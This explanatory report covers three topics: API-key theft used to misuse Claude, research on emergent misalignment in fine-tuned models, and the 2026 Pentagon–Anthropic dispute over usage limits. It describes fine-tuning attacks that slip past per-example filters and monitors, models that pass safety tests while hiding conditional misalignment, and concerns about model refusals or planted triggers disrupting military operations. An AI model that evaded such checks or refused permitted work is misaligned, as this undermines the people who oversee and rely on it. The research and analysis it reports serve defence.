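Anthropic says the attackers stole these keys from its customers and did not break into Anthropic's systems. It does not say whether the keys gave access to Claude through Anthropic or through a host. But it describes how the attackers wrote and tested their tools, which suggests it could read much of what they asked Claude to do. The attacks therefore probably ran on a service that Anthropic operates.

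These cases suggest that operating the service does not guarantee quick detection. Stored prompts can help investigators reconstruct an attack, but someone has to notice that the customer is behaving strangely. Some of the keys could have belonged to customers with zero data retention, which would have left Anthropic with less data to search. Anthropic does not say what first exposed the attacks or how soon it noticed them.

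In its September 2026 announcement *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic said that thefts of business customers' credentials "are difficult to detect without the ability to monitor traffic and detect abnormal behavior". Anthropic was promoting a monitoring system that stores prompts in the customer's own cloud. It was also defending its June decision to require 30 days of storage for its most capable models.

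The claim is plausible, but "traffic" could mean several things. A host can count requests and record when they arrive, where they come from and which model they use without keeping any prompts. That should be enough to spot a customer whose requests suddenly jump from a normal 500 a day to 85,000. It would be much less useful against the French-speaking hacker, who hid among the owners' normal requests. Catching that kind of attacker may require checking the content of requests. The thefts are good evidence for some kind of monitoring, but they do not show how much text anyone needs to keep, or for how long.

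### Few reported cases could mean two things

Most of the detailed cases of misuse through cloud platforms come from Microsoft or outside security researchers. Anthropic's February account covers cloud platforms and its own API together. Anthropic does not say in its September case studies on cyberattacks and influence operations whether anyone used Claude through a cloud platform.

Anthropic also chose those cases because they were notable or new, so they cannot show how common misuse was. It found most of the influence operations through its own investigations. It learned of others from outside tips, including one from OpenAI about activity in Kenya and one from a group that investigates Russia's Wagner mercenaries. Such tips could also reveal misuse on a host, but the developer would need the host's help to examine the account.

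Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), but we cannot tell from that total how many of the banned users, if any, reached Claude through a cloud company.

The number of cases that a company reports depends on three things:

reported cases = actual cases × share detected × share published

The public cannot tell from the number of reported cases alone whether a service has little misuse or poor monitoring. Suppose a developer's own service and a host's service each have 100 serious cases of misuse in a year, and both companies publish every case they find. If the developer detects half of its cases and the host detects 5%, they report 50 and five. The host would also report five if it had only ten cases and detected half of them.

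Misuse may be less common on cloud platforms because many of their customers are established companies with contracts and security staff, and because Microsoft vetted applicants in Azure OpenAI's early years. Criminals can still steal those companies' API keys.

Attackers also look for weak safeguards. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity abilities but found that the safeguards got in the way. It then switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's model, according to Anthropic, because its employees thought those models had weaker safeguards. Attackers would have the same reason to move to a host if they learned that it monitored customers less closely than the developer did.

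Companies could settle much of this by publishing, for each platform, the number of confirmed cases, the volume of traffic they monitored, who noticed each case first, and how many days passed between the first misuse and its discovery. If victims or outside researchers usually noticed misuse before the host did, the host's monitoring is probably weak.

Companies could also run controlled tests in which a team simulates the same attacks on each platform, using new accounts and keys that stand in for stolen ones. Each operator would then disclose which accounts it flagged and when. This would give a detection rate for a known number of attacks, though real attackers might behave differently.

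Another method is to compare two independent lists of cases. Suppose Amazon finds 40 hijacked accounts and customers separately report 20, with 10 accounts on both lists. Amazon has found half of the accounts that customers reported. If it has also found half of the accounts that customers did not report, there are about 80 hijacked accounts in total, including 30 that are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because Amazon and its customers are both more likely to notice an intruder who runs up a large bill.

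The companies that hold these records have different incentives to publish them. Anthropic can use stolen-key cases to argue for more monitoring, while a host that has promised customers not to store their prompts may prefer not to disclose misuse it failed to detect. An independent body could collect figures from both using the same definitions, without publishing any customer's prompts.

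## What later research found about fine-tuned models, 2025–2026

The criminals in the published misuse cases mostly used cloud-hosted models without modifying them. Customers of a fine-tuning service can modify the model first, and by 2024 researchers had shown how cheaply this removes its refusals. Someone still had to ask such a model for something harmful, but in February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that some fine-tuned models gave malicious answers even to innocent questions. They called this emergent misalignment.

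### Training on insecure code changed unrelated answers

Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exercises in which a user asked for Python code and the answer contained a security flaw, with no warning. In conversations that had nothing to do with code, the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*.

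In one control, the team trained the model on secure code. This did not cause the broad change, so the programming exercises alone could not explain it. In another, the team used insecure code, but the users in the examples said they wanted it for educational purposes. This did not seem to cause the change either, which suggested that the model was learning from the apparent intent behind the answers as well as from the flawed code.

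GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions, but researchers had picked those questions because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, according to Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). The lower figure is the better estimate of how often the model gave misaligned answers.

Researchers at OpenAI reproduced the effect and found that training data other than code could also cause it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. Every set of bad advice caused more misalignment than the insecure code did, while correct advice did not cause it. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked it for quick ways to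 make money.

Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. It is also harder to screen out, since a filter is less likely to catch a technical mistake than advice never to see a doctor. But the OpenAI team had generated these datasets artificially. When it used natural, human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. An honest company with some mistakes in its records may therefore face less risk than the main experiments suggest.

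### Some models change much more than others

Schreiber and Goldstein compared over a million answers from models trained on insecure and secure code. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 models with downloadable weights showed it consistently in two training runs. Both had more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), so the researchers suspected that larger models are more vulnerable.

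*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found no clear link with size. The researchers fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data, so that a model trained on bad medical advice would not count as broadly misaligned just for giving more of it.

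Their score measures how far a model moved toward the worst possible result:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model behaved badly in 20% of answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, the shift would be 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. The table gives the average shift for each model and the change in its scores on general ability tests. The number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

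| Model | Average shift | Change in ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost ability, since a less competent model makes more mistakes. Qwen3.8's near-zero score may also be misleading, because the fine-tuning method left part of its unusual architecture untouched and the model may have changed less.

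Different training data could explain some of the disagreement about size, because insecure code had a weak effect in the newer study. But Schreiber and Goldstein found an even stronger link with size when they trained models on medical data. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset, so another run might have given different results. Customers therefore can't assume that a small model is safe or that a large one will go wrong.

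Low rates of misaligned answers are particularly hard to interpret. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, reports that models trained on harmless data about aesthetic and scatological preferences gave misaligned answers 5.88% and 4.52% of the time, respectively. The rate in another group's test of deliberately misaligned code was 4.01%. A rate of about 5% is therefore weak evidence that the training data were harmful.

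### Villains in the training text

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", became more active after training on bad advice. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment.

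Their explanation is that a model learns from its initial training text to imitate many kinds of characters, including nasty ones. Examples of bad advice resemble what a nasty character would write, so fine-tuning on them strengthens that character, which affects answers on every subject. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the working that some reasoning models wrote before answering.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four other models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They traced the features to web text about villains, domination and harmful behaviour.

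Even if web text supplies these characters, changing that text may not be a good defence. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers made four models with different initial training data. Some behaved much better at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

The persona explanation has good support, because the behaviour changed when researchers changed the features, but it may be incomplete. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports experiments in which misalignment and recovery from it depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. Domingues and colleagues also point out that researchers have tested competing explanations on different models and datasets, which makes it hard to tell which is right.

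### Passing a safety test without being safe

Some early results suggested the damage was easy to repair. Wang and colleagues eliminated measured misalignment with about 200 harmless training examples. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned most of their task before becoming misaligned, so stopping training early preserved 93% of the learning on average. They could not stop GPT-4o's training partway, but training it with much smaller steps removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

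These precautions are useful, but a repaired model can still misbehave in particular contexts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard questions, and GPT-4.1 to no more than 2.1%.

The researchers then asked the same questions but told the models to format their answers as code. When 20% of the training data was insecure code, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Some misalignment remained even when only 5% of the data was insecure code, and after later training on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples.

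Unlike the hidden trigger that Qi and colleagues planted in GPT-3.5 Turbo, this problem can arise without anyone planting it. A company could mix some bad examples with many good ones, run a standard safety test and get a clean result. Its users might then encounter the problem when they ask about something resembling the bad examples. A better test would include questions based on the company's own data.

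The discovery also weakens one of the original controls, because GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code "for educational purposes" did become misaligned when test questions mentioned an educational purpose. The repairs can still be worthwhile, since they often reduce misalignment even in those contexts.

### Why screening examples one at a time has a limit

Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that filters cannot solve the screening problem if they judge each example separately. The 2023 and 2024 studies had left open whether better filters would solve it.

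If an attacker can teach a model something harmful using only examples that an honest customer might also upload, the filter must either accept them all or reject honest customers' data too. Making the filter better at recognising harmful text would not help, because the model learns the harmful lesson from a pattern across the dataset rather than from any single example.

The researchers built datasets of this kind and got them through OpenAI's screening. Their fine-tuned GPT-4o models then correctly answered 98.4% of 61 test questions about explosive devices. The questions were multiple choice, so correct answers fall far short of a complete set of instructions. The researchers did not consider this the most practical attack and did not expect it to increase risk in the short term.

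Their result applies only to screening that considers one item at a time. An operator can also look for suspicious patterns across the whole dataset, which it has before it serves the modified model. But large datasets contain many accidental patterns, and the researchers showed that an attacker could make the suspicious ones less obvious.

### Auditing the finished model

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tried giving the whole investigation to an AI agent. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, run code and write its own tests. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

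They tested this on eight malicious fine-tunes that basic content moderation had missed and on five benign ones, auditing each 20 times. The table shows how many audits of malicious fine-tunes raised an alarm. The false-alarm limit is the maximum share of audits of benign fine-tunes allowed to raise one.

| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
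| Standard safety test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, both models and tailored safety tests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The standard test did badly because many of the models gave harmful answers only to particular kinds of prompts. The agent could use the training data to work out what those prompts might look like and try them. It also learned to read and write the encoded messages from Halawi and colleagues' attack, which evaded several layers of protection in 2024 and looked nearly impossible to detect. The attack has become easier to detect as the models doing the checking have improved.

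The headline detection rate of 56.2% is encouraging but fragile. It was measured at a 1% false-alarm rate, which is a single audit because only 100 audits were of benign fine-tunes. If no false alarms are allowed, detection falls to 6.2%. Combining ten audits worked better. With access to only the training data and the two models, a second agent that reviewed the ten results detected 49.4% of malicious cases with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit.

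Even a 1% false-alarm rate could be a nuisance. Suppose customers submit 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which ten are malicious. An agent with a 56.2% detection rate would catch five or six of the ten and raise about 100 false alarms. Someone would have to investigate those alarms, perhaps by reading confidential training data. Some of the alarms might reveal real problems, since training on Alpaca or a rare language can accidentally weaken refusals.

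On a cloud platform, the host is the natural company to run such an audit because it has the training data and both versions of the model.

Another option is to examine the model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues could use the toxic persona feature to distinguish the aligned models they studied from the misaligned ones, sometimes before misalignment appeared in the answers. *CANARY* (2026) describes a method that looks for traces of harmful fine-tuning in a model's hidden states, the numbers it calculates while processing text. It is meant for cases where only 1% to 5% of the training data is harmful and the model's answers still look normal.

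These checks could catch problems that ordinary tests miss, and they do not require testers to guess the right question. But running them requires access to the model's internal activity, and the host and developer may each have only part of what is needed. For example, OpenAI has researched GPT-4o's features in detail, while Microsoft holds the copies that Azure customers have fine-tuned.

### Classifiers outside the fine-tuned model

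Fine-tuning changes only the customer's copy of the main model. A real-time classifier is a separate model with its own weights, so if the fine-tuned copy stops refusing to help with a biological weapon, the classifier can still detect the request or the answer and block it. The developer can also improve the classifier without retraining every customer's copy.

Davies and colleagues tested this kind of protection by using OpenAI's o1-mini model to monitor individual exchanges. One monitor looked for violations of OpenAI's rules and another for suspicious behaviour. The table shows how often two older attacks, from Halawi and colleagues, and two newer ones still produced correct answers.

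| Attacks and test questions | Correct answers without monitors | Correct answers with both monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Older attacks, explosives | 62.3% and 90.2% | 16.4% and 34.4% |
| Older attacks, copyright violations | 100% and 94.9% | 28.2% and 23.1% |
| Newer attacks, explosives | 98.4% and 98.4% | 96.7% and 82.0% |
| Newer attacks, copyright violations | 100% and 100% | 100% and 87.2% |

The monitors were quite effective against the older attacks because the encoded messages looked strange, even when o1-mini could not understand them. A more capable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could decode them and flagged many more as rule violations. A weak classifier may therefore miss violations that a stronger one would catch.

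The newer attacks got through because each exchange looked ordinary. A monitor would have to compare many stored exchanges to catch them, and Bedrock stored none when it introduced fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku.

External classifiers also miss harm they were not built to detect. Anthropic's first ASL-3 classifiers covered biological weapons, so they would not have stopped a fine-tuned model from giving subtly wrong financial advice. A broader classifier could look for bad advice, but it would have to distinguish right answers from wrong ones in many specialised fields, and it would probably block some correct answers too. External classifiers work well against a clear, narrow danger, but they do not replace testing the modified model.

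### Which models customers can still fine-tune

OpenAI has largely avoided the problem for its newest models by not offering them for public fine-tuning. In June 2026, the most capable OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune this way was GPT-4.1, according to *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026). GPT-4.1 dated from April 2025, and by November 2026 OpenAI was recommending GPT-6 models as replacements for it and other older models.

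OpenAI supports three fine-tuning methods. Supervised fine-tuning, the usual method, trains the model on example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement fine-tuning rewards the model's own answers when they score well. A customer wrote in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, that supervised fine-tuning was available only for GPT-4.1 and its variants, and reinforcement fine-tuning only for o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model.

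OpenAI is also closing its self-serve service in stages:

- On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there.
- From July 2, customers could start new jobs only if they had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On January 6, 2027, the remaining customers will lose the ability to start new jobs.
- On January 14, 2027, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will shut down, along with the copies that customers have fine-tuned.

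OpenAI does not give a reason in this timetable. Possible reasons include safety, the cost of running the service, and lower demand, since newer models need less training to follow instructions. Withholding fine-tuning protects a model more reliably than an audit that misses nearly half of attacks. But it also takes fine-tuning away from legitimate customers, such as companies that use it to make a small model faster or more consistent.

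The timetable covers only OpenAI's own platform. Microsoft runs fine-tuning for OpenAI's models on Azure as a separate service. On Bedrock, Anthropic offered only Claude 3 Haiku for fine-tuning and, like OpenAI, withheld its most capable model of the time.

Anyone with enough computing power can also fine-tune a model whose weights are public, such as DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the two large models in which Schreiber and Goldstein consistently found emergent misalignment. Someone who does this on their own computers does not have to pass a host's data screening or safety tests, and can leave out external classifiers.

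## The Pentagon and Anthropic dispute who sets the limits, 2026

At the start of 2026, Anthropic still prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person deciding. Although Anthropic could not enforce either ban on a classified network, the Pentagon wanted both removed. By March, the Pentagon had declared the company a risk to national security.

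### From contract talks to a government-wide ban

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses" by the department, its contractors and their subcontractors, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two bans.

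On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general rule by ordering the department to include an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December to early March. Amodei objected partly on practical grounds, saying Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

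Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

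Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon, Microsoft and Google do business with the military, so his ban, taken literally, would have stopped them from selling Claude to anyone.

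Agencies began complying the same day. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its USAi service, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access, and the Treasury and State Department followed. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

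### Could Anthropic interfere with a military operation?

Michael warned in his memo justifying the designation that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. Whether this was possible depends on what control Anthropic had over Claude.

A developer can restrict a customer through a contract term, a technical safeguard or the power to withdraw service. The table compares how each could restrict use of Claude Gov and of OpenAI's classified service as OpenAI described it before deployment.

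| Form of control | Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified service |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | Forbids two uses, but Anthropic cannot see whether the Pentagon complies | Sets limits, and OpenAI's security-cleared staff may notice a breach |
| Technical safeguard | Trained refusals, plus a monitoring tool that cannot block anything | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
| Withdrawal of service | Anthropic can withhold new models but cannot shut down an installed one | OpenAI can terminate the contract if the government breaks its terms |

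Michael's claim was wrong for Claude Gov because Anthropic had no access to the installed model. The government eventually dropped the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

A weaker version of the claim is plausible, because Claude keeps its trained refusals on any network. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that the government's evidence included refusals of requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. A refusal at the wrong moment could delay an operation even if nobody at Anthropic knew about or wanted the refusal.

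But a refusal of this kind is closer to a product defect than to sabotage. Before installing the model, the Pentagon could test Claude with realistic prompts, count the refusals and reject the model if there were too many. The 2025 refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which the government cited repeatedly, did not involve Claude Gov.

Anthropic could also train hidden behavior into a future model. Government lawyers argued in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to Huamani (2026) in *Judge*. They had a point, because the Pentagon's tests could miss a secret trigger like the one Qi and colleagues planted in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

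However, this risk exists with every developer's models. The government offered no evidence that Anthropic had tried to plant such behaviour or intended to. A contract allowing all lawful uses would not have removed the risk, because a developer willing to sabotage its customer secretly could sign it and do so anyway. The Pentagon was still trying to agree such a contract with Anthropic on March 4, which suggests it was not very worried about sabotage.

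Michael's most serious practical complaint was about exceptions to the red lines. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time if it needed to cross one. A commander responding to an attack might have only minutes, and should not have to depend on reaching someone at a software company.

This would have been a bad procedure, but Anthropic could not have enforced it through Claude Gov because the installed model could not pause for the company's approval. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also treated the proposal as an offer to make exceptions to the usage policy, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions.

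The Pentagon also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. Anthropic submitted press reports identifying the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The executive had made the comment to a software vendor, and the government's records do not show whether the concern was about law, ethics or Claude's abilities. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to the use. Officers could reasonably have found the episode unsettling, but it does not show that Anthropic tried to stop the operation or Claude's use in it.

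### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, limits that sound much like Anthropic's.

The Pentagon may have accepted OpenAI's limits and not Anthropic's partly because of how they were worded. OpenAI tied its limits largely to existing law and Pentagon policy, such as the rules on when a person must control a weapon. Such limits mostly forbid what the Pentagon already may not do, whereas Anthropic wanted to forbid some uses even if they were lawful.

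OpenAI appears to have kept more technical control than Anthropic ever had, because it planned to run the classifiers itself. Its security-cleared staff could investigate what the classifiers flagged if the Pentagon let them see it. They could also tell OpenAI if they thought the Pentagon had broken the agreement. OpenAI did not claim that these staff would approve military operations.

A company that can update classifiers on a running service can more easily disrupt an operation than one that delivers a model and loses access to it. It could even do so by accident, if a badly tuned update blocked legitimate requests. If the Pentagon's main worry had been that a developer might change a system during a war, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more than Anthropic's. The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI more because OpenAI had accepted its basic principle. That is reasonable to consider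 when choosing a supplier, but it has little to do with whether the supplier is technically able to change the system.

In an internal memo that the press later published, Amodei called the "safety layer" OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed to "safety theater". He was criticising a rival on the day he lost the Pentagon's business, so his criticism is weak evidence about OpenAI's safeguards. The real test is how often the classifiers stop prohibited uses on the classified network, and OpenAI's announcement came too early to include any results.

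Google and xAI had received Pentagon awards alongside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. MeriTalk reported Michael as saying that by June 2026 the department was deploying OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini across classified networks with little disruption. He said it had by then completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic.

Hegseth's January rule is the clearest indication of the terms Google and xAI accepted. It covered every Defense Department contract for AI services, so any new contract with either company should allow any lawful use. Hegseth also said that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, which suggests they offered little resistance. But either company could have negotiated additional limits, as OpenAI did, and the rule does not specify who runs the classifiers or reads the logs.

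The January rule applied to the Defense Department, not to civilian agencies. Trump's February order covered the whole government, but it banned one company and set no contract terms for the others.

### Lin rules for Anthropic

Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C., on March 9. It needed two cases because Hegseth had used two laws, and challenges to one of them go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington.

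In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the first law. She said that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it could stop using Claude, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. judge blocks Pentagon’s ‘Orwellian notion’* (2026). Her order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from switching to another supplier.

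Lin made a final ruling on August 27. The first law, Section 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Congress passed the law in 2010 out of concern about attacks through global technology supply chains. Lin found that this definition did not cover a US company that openly refused two uses of its product.

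Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his announcement, and Michael had written in his memo that the company's risk level had risen partly because of its hostility "through the press". The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. Lin disagreed, partly because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for about two years. During that time, the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret clearance and, outside the talks over the restrictions, only positive feedback.

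The government's conduct after the designation also hurt its case. In April, Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with advanced cybersecurity abilities, and talked with the White House about working together. News reports said the National Security Agency had begun deploying the model. Officials would have had little reason to hold these talks or deploy the model if they believed Anthropic was likely to sabotage its models.

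Finally, Lin found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. Anthropic could then have explained that it had no access to deployed models, which would have corrected the main error in Michael's memo.

Lin's ruling was a clear victory for Anthropic, but it did not restore the company's position at the Pentagon. Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the department and its contractors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Anthropic still had that status because the designation under the second law remained in force.

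### The appeals court rules for the Pentagon

The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). On April 8, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation under this law while it considered the case. The court weighed possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

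The three judges were already divided when they heard arguments on May 19. Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and Gregory Katsas worried that it "might not work in ways the government wants", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao and Katsas upheld the designation on September 25, and Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

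The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Under FASCSA, a supply chain risk includes the possibility that "any person" might sabotage a product or otherwise manipulate it to disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile acts such as inserting malicious code. The majority read the word more broadly, reasoning that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks. Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the law did not require bad intent.

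Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained that the majority relied on Anthropic's control over training and the possibility of future updates. The majority therefore did not need the abandoned claim about access to deployed models. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was involved.

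| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Bad motive required | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Effect of skipped procedures | Harmful | Harmless |
| Result | Lin struck down the designation | The appeals court upheld the designation |

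In the first three rows, both rulings can stand because the laws use different words, and Lin's interpretation of one does not decide the meaning of the other. The next two rows are harder to reconcile because the courts were judging the same events. Lin better explains Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, which contained insults and reached far beyond military systems. The appeals court has a reasonable explanation for the narrower decision to remove Claude from defence work, since Anthropic had long criticised military uses of AI and the Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term.

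The majority's treatment of refusals is less convincing. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under this reading they all manipulate their models. The Pentagon could reasonably decide that Claude's refusals made it a poor choice for a particular job. But if ordinary safety training counts as a supply chain risk whenever the Pentagon objects to the result, the law gives the department great power over how developers build models. According to Steptoe, Henderson thought FASCSA, like the first law, required malicious intent.

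Under the ruling, contractors have to remove Claude from Defense Department work only if a contracting officer gives them specific written instructions, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Lin's injunction still blocked Hegseth's broader ban, so Amazon could sell Claude to a bank while also selling cloud services to the military.

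### October to December

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and let him skip the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

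That is hard to believe, given how many companies sell the government software with usage restrictions. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), a Lawfare article from November 20, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, but they show that the September decision may not be final. The case was still pending in November.

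Michael defended the label on CNBC on November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He said that companies developing weapons for the Pentagon could not depend on Claude because Anthropic's terms prohibited weapons development and "battlefield management applications", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he said it did not use it for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refused to do, which did not rule out some other uses.

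Michael's description of the restrictions does not match the other evidence. Anthropic had agreed to drop almost all of them by early 2026, and RedState, which is sympathetic to the administration, reported that the company allowed Claude to help develop weapons. Michael may have been describing Anthropic's standard commercial policy, which contractors would have to accept when buying the ordinary version of Claude, rather than the terms Anthropic had offered the Pentagon.

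### Who should set the limits?

The first argument for the Pentagon is that it has democratic authority, which Anthropic's executives lack. If each supplier could add its own rules, the military might have to follow different rules for its satellites, trucks and AI models, and a change of management at any supplier could alter them.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, made a version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses. His concern is strongest when the military has already built a tool into its operations, because it may not be able to replace the tool quickly.

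Anthropic can answer that a supplier should be free to decide what it sells and for what purpose. Anthropic knows more than its customer about where its model fails, and if it sells the model for a use it considers unsafe, it could be partly responsible for any deaths that result. Congress may also take years to write rules for a new technology. "Lawful" is a weak limit on AI surveillance if, as Amodei argued, lawmakers never considered what AI would make possible.

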